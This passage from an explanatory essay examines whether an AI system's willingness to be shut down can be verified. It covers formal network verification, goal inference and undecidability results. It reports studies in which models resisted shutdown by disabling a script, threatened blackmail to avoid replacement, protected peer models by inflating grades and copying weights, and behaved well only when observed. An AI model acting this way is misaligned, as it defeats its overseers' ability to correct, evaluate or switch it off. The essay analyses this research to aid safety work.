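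*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether explanations of how a model works can shorten proofs about its performance. It used small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. Knowing that the model attends mostly to the largest number makes it possible to bound the influence of the smaller ones for many lists at once.

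"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely led to tighter bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights that have no recognizable pattern and that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume the worst about each of these errors, and the worst cases add up.

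The guarantee also differs from the one for the coffee robot because it is a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs. A proof of 99 per cent accuracy would allow failures on up to 1 per cent of inputs, and these could be the cases in which somebody presses the off switch.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends explanations found for one input to a small region around that input. It applies a related method to the outputs of two pretrained language models, BERT-tiny with 4.4 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million. The region covers small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model.

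The method relies on a safety factor, which the researchers had to raise to 2.0 before they found no false certificates in 450 checks using random samples and a targeted search for counterexamples. At one size of region, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the share of certified cases from 54 to 40 per cent. The results are useful evidence about a much larger language model than the competition's transformers, but they are weaker than a proof, because a factor that removes all the errors found in 450 checks may not remove those in the next 450. GPT-3 also has about 1,400 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

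### The network in its surroundings

So far, each proof has concerned a single pass through a network. A robot uses its network repeatedly, and each action changes the next input. Suppose the coffee robot covers a fifth of its route per step and the stop signal takes two steps to arrive. The network stops the robot as soon as b is 1, as the proof requires, but the robot may have covered another 40 per cent of its route since the signal was sent.

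*Closed-loop verification* therefore combines the network with a model of its surroundings. One method calculates a set containing every state the system could reach in one step, then repeats the calculation from that set. If each step widens the interval for d by 0.01 at each end, the interval grows by 1, the length of the entire route, after 50 steps, and the bounds are still correct but no longer useful.

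Another method looks for an *invariant*, a set of states that the system never leaves. For the coffee robot, this could be the set of states in which the wire is intact and the owner can reach the switch within ten seconds. It is enough to prove that every action the robot might take in one of these states leads to another state in the set. The owner can then always reach the switch, however long the robot runs. This method would also detect the robot that locks the door, because locking it keeps the owner from reaching the switch in time.

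The competition had two test sets of this type. In one, called cersyve, a network defines the set of safe states for a control task. The verifier checks that every state in the set meets the safety constraint and that the system can't leave it. Each state consists of two to six numbers, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The best tools solved all 12 problems, proving six specifications and refuting six.

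The other is the drone controller in the table. The verifier checks whether this controller keeps the drone stable. To make this easier, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone has to show separately how far the real drone can deviate from it.

To verify claims about the off switch, the model of the robot's surroundings must include its owner. A model of the kitchen can describe doors and wires well enough to check whether she can reach the switch. But whether the robot could talk her out of pressing it depends on how she reacts to what it says, and there are no equations for that as there are for physical motion.

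A loop also affects whether the verifier can check every case, even in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a network with an input of L bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs and finishes its calculation on each, so one could test them all with unlimited time. If the same network runs in a loop as an agent, it may never stop, and a check defined for one output no longer settles what the agent does. They recommend building in a guarantee, such as a step counter, that the system always reaches a final state that no input can make it leave. This makes the question answerable in principle but not in practice. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 tokens.

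### Which inputs mean "switch it off"?

Every specification for a network begins with a set of inputs. For the two-unit network, the set "b = 1 and d between 0 and 1" leaves out faults in the button. If a worn contact delivers 0.8 instead of 1 when the whole route lies ahead, z is 1.2 − 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the robot continues. A verifier can include such faults by widening the range of b. For example, the robot stops for every b from 0.84 to 1.

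Proofs about image networks usually cover only small changes to a particular photograph, which capture little of the variety a camera might see. In MetaRoom, a test set for indoor robots, the specifications allow the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a tiny fraction of a degree. Even proofs for a few thousand photographs leave almost all other images unchecked, including any that contain a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

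A more ambitious approach is to put another network in front of the one being verified. In several of the competition's test sets, a *generative* network turns a few numbers into an image. One such network generates a view of the road with a vehicle at a given distance, using one number for the distance and four for the rest of the scene. The verifier can then cover all combinations of these five numbers within a range. The same approach could produce images of an owner reaching for a switch, but the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never generates an image of someone using her left hand, the proof doesn't cover that case, and the result doesn't reveal the gap.

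Text is harder still because small changes to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while very different sentences can mean the same. One of the two networks in the test set safeNLP recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To deal with the variety of phrasing, its designers take a sentence, produce variations with the same meaning, and use a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains all these lists, and the verifier checks that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

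The networks have only about 4,000 parameters each, and the two best tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 specifications and refuting 662. A refutation may not matter much, because the counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a variation that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

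One could build such a set for shutdown, starting with "Please switch yourself off" and its variations. It would be much harder to include every input from which a capable system could infer that its operators want to shut it down. They might say "That'll be all for tonight", send an invoice for its replacement or ask a colleague where the main switch is. "Turn it off" might refer to the robot or to the radio. Whether an input belongs to the set depends on what the operators want, which isn't a property of the words or pixels, and nobody knows how to write it as a range of numbers.

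Training a second network to recognize these inputs would leave the same problem, because a verifier would then need a specification for the recognizer. As an alternative to verification, Melo and colleagues propose a judge program that checks each output while the system is running and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, but they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For shutdown, the judge would have to recognize what the operators want and whether a reply or an action works against it.

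A separate stop signal avoids these difficulties in verifying obedience, because engineers can state exactly which voltages count as a press. It doesn't help verify what the robot does before the signal arrives, for example after it overhears its owner saying she is about to turn it off.

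## Finding out what a trained system is aiming at

How a robot acts before anyone tries to switch it off depends on what it is trying to achieve. A trained network has no written goal, so a verifier would first have to find out whether its weights encode one and, if so, which. The network's behaviour gives only limited evidence about this.

### Reward and goal

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets the network act, calculates a reward and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to select networks, from the mesa-objective, which a network pursues if it has learned to plan. Training pushes the two objectives to agree only in situations that come up during training.

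Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced a mismatch in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to play well without learning to seek the coin.

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking in optimal policies, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a trained agent does not necessarily aim at reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. A network trained to fetch coffee might end up aiming at coffee or at following a certain route, or it might have nothing that should be called a goal.

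Suppose the coffee robot's designers train it with a reward of 10 for shutdown, so that pressing the switch makes no difference to its total reward. If nobody presses the switch during training, the algorithm never uses that number, and given the same random choices, it produces the same weights as it would with a shutdown reward of 0. A verifier could prove that the two reward functions differ, but the robots would still be identical. POST training, which tries to teach an agent not to prefer runs of one length over another, also depends on what the network learns from the reward.

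### Two goals that pass the same tests

The verifier could ignore the reward and infer the goal from what the robot does. Suppose the verifier can safely assume that the robot maximizes expected utility and knows how likely the owner is to press the switch. The owner presses it with probability 0.05 in the test kitchen and 0.2 in the office where the robot will work. The table compares two robots whose utility functions differ only in the value they assign to shutdown.

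| Value of shutdown | Test kitchen: working normally | Test kitchen: disabling first | Office: working normally | Office: disabling first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

In the test kitchen, both robots fetch the coffee, leave the switch alone and stop when the owner presses it. A million further tests at the same probability wouldn't distinguish them. But in the office, the robot that gets nothing for shutdown disables its switch.

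Ng and Russell (2000) described the general problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an observed policy is optimal, each of its actions must be at least as good as every alternative. This gives a set of inequalities that the reward function must satisfy, but many reward functions do. A reward of 0 for everything always satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal.

For the coffee robot, leaving the switch alone shows that 10(1 − p) + pS ≥ 9, where S is the value of shutdown. This means

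S ≥ 10 − 1/p.

Tests at p = 0.05 show only that S is at least −10. Tests at p = 0.2 raise this lower bound to 5, and tests in which a press is certain raise it to 9. If the robot loses c instead of 1 by disabling the switch, the bound becomes 10 − c/p, so with c = 0.01 and a certain press, S must be at least 9.99. Tests therefore reveal the most about the incentive when the robot loses little by disabling the switch and a press is likely.

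*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of data unaffected. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so one can't tell from that policy which of the two reward functions it optimizes. Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred function will be used. One that makes no difference in the kitchen where the data was collected may matter in another kitchen, where the same actions have different probabilities of leading to each outcome.

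### The planner is unknown too

The limit on S relied on knowing how the robot plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption and treated a policy as the joint product of a goal and a planner. Suppose the robot leaves its switch alone in the office as well. At least four explanations fit:

- Shutdown is worth 10 to it, and it plans well.
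- Shutdown is worth 0, but it counts only the next step's reward.
- Its goal is the exact opposite of the one in the first explanation, and it always picks the worst option.
- It has no goal and follows a habit.

The two explanations lead to different predictions if someone changes the robot. A software update that lets it look further ahead would leave the switch safe under the first explanation but endanger it under the second.

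More data doesn't help, because all four can fit the complete policy. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd pairs of goal and planner are about as simple as any pair that fits. An observer has to bring in an assumption about the planner from elsewhere.

Researchers who measure preferences routinely assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates social and environmental preferences from 15 choice tests. It assumes a Boltzmann rule, under which the better option is chosen more often as its advantage grows, plus occasional random choices. Even with this assumption, the choices don't fully determine the utilities. Suppose a robot disables its switch on 73 per cent of mornings. The Boltzmann rule fits this behaviour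 if disabling the switch has a utility advantage of 1. It fits equally well if the advantage is 10 and the robot's choices are ten times less sensitive to utility.

All four explanations describe the same behaviour, so a behavioural specification doesn't depend on which one we choose. But if nothing determines the utility function, there may be no single answer to how much the robot would gain from being certain to survive.

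### Asking language models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure utilities directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders and several times over, so the result was a probability. To these probabilities they fitted a model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

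P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time.

The fit was better in larger language models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

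In one finding related to self-preservation, GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also chose against futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as declining corrigibility, though they add that it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. The result also applies to changes in a model's values, not to the model being switched off. However, larger models mostly chose against gaining power by coercion.

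Even if these answers are accurate, they give the verifier only part of what it needs. A choice between outcomes can reveal a survival term, but the coffee robot has no such term, so it would pass this questionnaire and still disable its off switch.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) also gives reason to doubt that the answers express one stable ranking. The researchers took 100 of the statements, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 did so at every step in 41 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The measure is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and the rewritten statements appear to leave out the self-preservation outcomes.

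*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that inconsistencies in a model's choices are random noise around a single ranking. If that were true, a model that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Language models systematically break this rule, even when the wording and the order of the options are fixed. A model may therefore have several rankings, and a verifier who finds that one places no value on survival would have to check the others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported similar limits for surveys of cultural values in language models in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

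Zhou and Ackerman (2026) present the most direct challenge in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Independent judges compared work done for outcomes the model had ranked high with work done for outcomes it had ranked low.

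| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better or worse work, but the promised outcomes didn't reliably change its quality. The experiment shows that a measured preference is weak evidence of an incentive. It doesn't rule out survival as an incentive, because Zhou and Ackerman offered outcomes such as lives saved in a given country, never the model's own survival.

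### Experiments with shutdown

Other researchers threaten to switch the model off instead of giving it a questionnaire. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI agents, gave models simple maths problems, which they fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, Palisade warned them in a message that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems, for example by disabling the script.

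Schlatter and colleagues (2026) published the results for 13 models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown had priority over literally everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

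Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports a rise from 93 to 97 per cent for Grok 4 under stricter wording. The difference may be due to where the instruction appeared, because Palisade tried it both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were simply confused about what they were supposed to do. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate use of the command as non-compliance, even a quick look at the shutdown script, so their figures are not comparable with Palisade's.

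| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown message comes without warning | 7% |
| The user has said that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user has also said that this has priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment gives little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs.

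This is convincing, but only about a survival term, and the coffee robot has an incentive to preserve itself without one. Once the coffee is on the desk, the ordinary coffee robot loses nothing by being switched off, so it would also let its owner switch it off. The last row of the table is therefore what we would expect from a system that resists shutdown only to finish its work. Telling the model that shutdown has priority resembles raising the value of shutdown, or ranking obedience above the task.

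A reader of the post made much the same objection, that a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt its task is following exactly the reasoning behind Omohundro's drives. One of the researchers replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If it comes from the prompt, the user can override it with another sentence, which may not work on a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next. This difference affects how dangerous the system is, but goals that come from prompts also make verification harder, because the system has a different goal to check for every prompt.

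Thorstad gives further reasons to be cautious about Palisade's results. The results come from one task in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model.

In an Anthropic study, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had models read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same aims, which an unfinished task does not easily explain. Lynch and colleagues could not say how much of this came from a wish to survive, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the set-up. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers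 attribute such findings largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without that language, sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing.

### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another AI system from shutdown, a goal that no prompt had assigned. They gave the model the job of grading the other system or looking after its files. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other system being shut down. The model learned about its past dealings with this system from company documents or a summary in its memory, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

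All eight models acted to protect the other system in some runs. They inflated its grades, switched off the shutdown setting, copied its weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they thought someone was watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when a partner existed, and in 1 per cent when none did.

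*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found the same tendency to favour trusted partners in most scenarios. The rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose his job, the protection across the four models tested was about as strong as it was for the AI partner.

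The goal of finishing a task can't explain these results, since the models had to do the task badly to protect their partner. But the result for human employees is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may have learned a general reluctance to harm colleagues, or may have been acting out a role from fiction. Dawn Song, who led the original study, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the reason.

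Whatever the cause, a specification that mentions only the robot's own switch would not cover this behaviour, just as it does not cover the copy without a button. Narrow tests can mislead in a similar way, because one kind of misbehaviour can become rarer while another becomes more common. The replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rate at which it copied weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, but the rate at which it behaved well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5 per cent, and the total for all types of misbehaviour hardly changed. The pattern may not hold for other models.

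### What a clean record can bound

Tests can't prove that a failure never happens, but they can limit how often it happens. If a system fails with probability f in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f for which this is still at least 5 per cent is about

f = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean trials, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For the 500 clean runs with o3, the limit is 0.6 per cent.

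These limits are useful, but a rate of 0.3 per cent would still allow 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Showing that a robot resists fewer than one in a million shutdowns takes about three million trials in which it never resists.

The trials also have to be independent. If a network always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating one test a thousand times provides only one piece of evidence. The limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the tests. If the tests represent nine-tenths of the situations the robot will meet, it could fail in all the others, and its overall failure rate could exceed 10 per cent however many trials it passes.

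The coffee robot that gets nothing for shutdown would pass 1,000 tests at a press probability of 0.05, and the 0.3 per cent limit would be correct for that kitchen. But the robot would have its incentive of 0.5 throughout those tests, and it would fail every morning in the office.

### Models that recognise tests

A system may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. In 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once with a shutdown message, its written reasoning considered whether the message was part of the challenge. When the user had announced the message in advance, there were fewer such failures, but 89 per cent of them included this reasoning. Suspecting a test probably made the model look more resistant here than it otherwise would, because it treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve.

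In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) addresses the opposite error, where a system behaves well only in tests. He proves that if two systems differ only in behavior that an evaluation can't observe, no evaluation of that kind can distinguish them. He calls this normative indistinguishability. The theorem assumes that the evaluation is finite, that systems can react to cues that go along with being tested, and that such a pair exists among the possible systems.

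The proof depends mostly on the last assumption and is short once that is granted. The theorem shows that more tests with the same cues can't settle whether a model hides its aims, though it doesn't show that any existing model does. Santos-Grueiro adds two demonstrations that such pairs are easy to build. In the first, an agent in a grid world avoids lava when it sees guardrails, which are present in all 1,000 test layouts, but takes a short cut through the lava when they are missing. In the second, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt makes clear that it is being evaluated, and its behaviour changed when the prompt conveyed this only indirectly.

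He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can diverge. Let I be the information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, with both equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

Suppose the coffee robot's surroundings let it guess whether it is being tested with 55 per cent accuracy. Then I = 0.005, and the limit is 10 percentage points. At 90 per cent accuracy the limit is 86 points, and if the robot always knows, the formula excludes nothing. So making tests realistic helps more than running many of them. But to use the limit, a verifier has to know how accurate the best possible guess is, and a capable network may pick up cues that its testers never noticed. For example, a staged press of the off switch may come at a tidier moment than a real one.

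### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone is consistent with several goals, so further evidence would have to come from inside the system. The easiest source is the reasoning that many models write down before they act. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, Kimi K2.5's written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which it misbehaved. This helps to rule out simple mistakes. It is weaker evidence of what caused the misbehaviour, because Kimi K3 listed more reasons when it had more room to reason, and a longer text may just mention more of them.

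Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside the network instead. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal values, to predict the utilities they had measured. In larger models the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities, so the information is present inside those models. This doesn't show that the models use it to decide. The probes also learned from forced choices, so they share the limits of those choices. A stronger test would be to change the internal values and see whether the behaviour changes.

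One commenter on the DeepMind post similarly proposed that researchers look for an internal direction that represents avoiding shutdown, and check whether certain prompts push the model along it. If they could use such a direction to increase and decrease the model's resistance, that would be much better evidence of a cause than a count of sabotaged scripts.

Failing to find a self-preservation incentive would be harder to interpret, because the incentive may not be stored in one place. The coffee robot's gain from survival appears only when its planner combines the value of coffee with the chance of being switched off, and the planner may never compute that gain if its task doesn't require it. To show that a network has no such incentive, researchers would have to account for everything in it that affects its choices. Compact proofs have come close to that only for very small transformers.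 For language models, Santos-Grueiro says it is still an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a habit tied to particular situations.

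## What computability theory rules out

Tests and probes examine one system at a time. No program can take a description of an arbitrary agent and its surroundings and always determine whether the agent will ever resist shutdown. The proof is short. But the result rules out only a program that works for every agent, and several writers have drawn conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

### A robot that waits for a program to finish

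Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which is which in every case. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. If D's answer is yes, G runs forever, and if the answer is no, G stops. When G is given its own text, D's answer about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. This question, known as the halting problem, is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case.

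Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every robot, whether it will ever resist shutdown. For any program P, one can build a robot that runs P in the background and disables its off switch if and only if P finishes. A checker that was right about every robot would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi's agent sits in a dummy environment and idles until P finishes, so the result holds even without a complicated world or a clever planner.

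Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any property of behaviour. A property is undecidable if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't. Whether a program has fewer than 100 lines is decidable, because that depends on its text.

An incentive isn't purely a matter of behaviour, since two robots can act alike and gain different amounts from survival. But the same method works on a utility function directly. Suppose the robot's reward depends on the number of cups it has delivered:

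```
function reward(cups, running):
    r = 10 * cups
    if running and P finishes within cups steps:
        r = r + 1
    return r
```

This function always returns a number, because it runs P for a limited number of steps. If P never finishes, `running` makes no difference. If P finishes after 4,000 steps, a robot that has delivered 4,000 cups earns 1 extra for being on. So no program can decide, for every reward function, whether it contains a survival term.

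A checker can avoid this problem in two simple ways. If the robot can deliver at most 1,000 cups, the checker can try every input. Alternatively, it can reject any function that reads `running`. This second method is sound, provided no other input reveals whether the robot is on, but it isn't complete, because it rejects the function above even when P never finishes and the extra line is harmless.

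### All robots, or this one

For any single robot, a correct checker trivially exists. The robot will either resist at some point or it won't, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about it. Undecidability arises only when one program has to handle infinitely many robots. The theorem is therefore compatible with the earlier proofs about the coffee robot's planner and the network with two units.

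In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) had earlier reduced the halting problem to the problem of deciding whether a program harms people. The title overstates what such a reduction can prove. The reduction shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it harms people, but it doesn't show whether a particular system can escape a particular form of containment.

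Some individual programs are still very hard to verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if one isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test.

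One can also design a robot that a given verifier cannot approve. Suppose the robot searches for a contradiction in the verifier's own axioms and cuts the wire if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the robot never cuts the wire. But Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the verifier cannot prove that this robot is safe. A verifier with an extra axiom stating that the original axioms are consistent could prove the robot safe in a line or two, but people would then have to trust the extra axiom.

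Neither example is much of an obstacle in practice, because a buyer can refuse a robot that connects a search for prime numbers to its off switch.

### Systems made of proven parts

Nayebi concludes that overseers have to restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response. He considers the first option unlikely in practice, but Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary system, but argue that designers shouldn't start with one.

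As an alternative, Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way, and all of them will have the property. Their example is the running time of a neural network. One layer takes a fixed number of steps, and so does any finite stack of layers, so such a network always finishes.

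This is a good answer to the undecidability theorem, but it is difficult to find operations that preserve obedience. Putting two robots in the same room doesn't always preserve it. In the table-lifting example, each robot would wait for its owner when alone, but together they could bypass her.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the step counter they recommend makes questions about a system decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. For example, suppose a counter switches the coffee robot off after 50 steps, and its owner presses the off switch with probability 0.02 at each step until then. For a job that takes all 50 steps, certain survival is worth an extra 6.36, so the robot disables the owner's switch even though the counter is certain to halt it.

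They suggest that the utility function could also enforce the limit, with a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward the system could earn. This would give the robot a strong reason to be off after step 50, but it wouldn't remove the robot's reason to stay on until then. If the robot couldn't stop itself at step 50, it would also have a reason to make someone else stop it.

### Every finite machine

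In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. A structure here is a set of objects with relations between them, such as a floor plan in which some rooms are next to others.

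The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of P on a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other. A complete run fits on some finite grid if and only if P finishes, so the statement "this grid contains no complete run of P" is true of every finite grid exactly when P never finishes.

So a verifier cannot have a general method for proving that robots are safe in all finite kitchens. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety in one fixed finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a particular robot with a known amount of memory in a particular model of a kitchen, and it doesn't refute Melo and colleagues on that case. It also allows proofs that cover infinitely many cases, such as the proof that, for all values of p, V, S and c, the coffee robot disables its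 switch exactly when p(V − S) > c.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the universal guarantee is needed because an advanced system may rewrite itself into any configuration. His second main theorem concerns an update rule that turns one program into another. The rule must make at least one safe program unsafe, and must not turn the program that never answers into a safe one. Its effect may depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. Under these conditions, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will change its safety status.

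From this he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all programs and the conclusion is about the history of one. Let "safe" mean that a program gives an answer for every input, and consider this update rule:

- If the program's answer to input 0 is 0, the new program runs forever on every other input.
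- Otherwise, the new program adds 1 to each of the old program's answers.

The rule meets the theorem's conditions, because it turns the program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one. But it turns the program that always answers 1 into one that always answers 2, then 3, and so on. This program never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe. A similar proof could work for a robot that learns a new recipe each day but cannot alter its stop routine.

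He also proves that every "bounded" verifier, one with access only to a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, can be fooled at every stage by some sequence of programs. Such a verifier is a reasonable model of testing, but a verifier that reads the code can cover all inputs at once, as the symbolic check of the coffee robot's reward function did.

He also claims that a supervisor has to be as general as the system it checks, so every supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. Proof checkers are a counterexample. A small program can check a proof that took a very capable system to find, and people can verify that program separately.

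One practical point in the preprint does apply to individual systems. If a system starts running its new version before the verifier has finished checking it, that version runs for a time without anyone knowing whether it is safe. The only way to prevent this is to make the system wait until the check is finished.

### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle's paper, also a preprint, is about what a gatekeeper can establish by reading programs before they run. The gatekeeper's rulebook can be any length, but each "yes" must come with finite evidence that a machine can check. The main theorem covers three requirements, which have close counterparts for the off switch.

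| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never cuts the wire | yes | no |
| Whenever a press comes, the robot eventually stops | no | no |
| Two paired runs have the same sequence of events, for an observer without a clock | no | no |
| Any of these over a limited number of steps and cases | yes | yes, but this can take a very long computation |

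Seeing a robot cut the wire to its off switch proves that it misbehaves, but an intact wire doesn't prove that it never will. If the robot is told to stop without a deadline, it can be impossible to confirm even that it has disobeyed, because it may still stop later. One corollary in Nayebi mistakenly classifies the misbehaving agents with a formula that describes the others, but this doesn't affect the main theorem.

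The third row depends on there being no clock. Without one, an observer who sees nothing happen in one run cannot tell whether the next event is late or will never come. By contrast, the formula in the earlier section on specifications compares presses step by step, so a difference shows up at a definite step and evidence can confirm it.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the program never performs the action and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program, so the safe programs that a rulebook fails to approve aren't necessarily huge.

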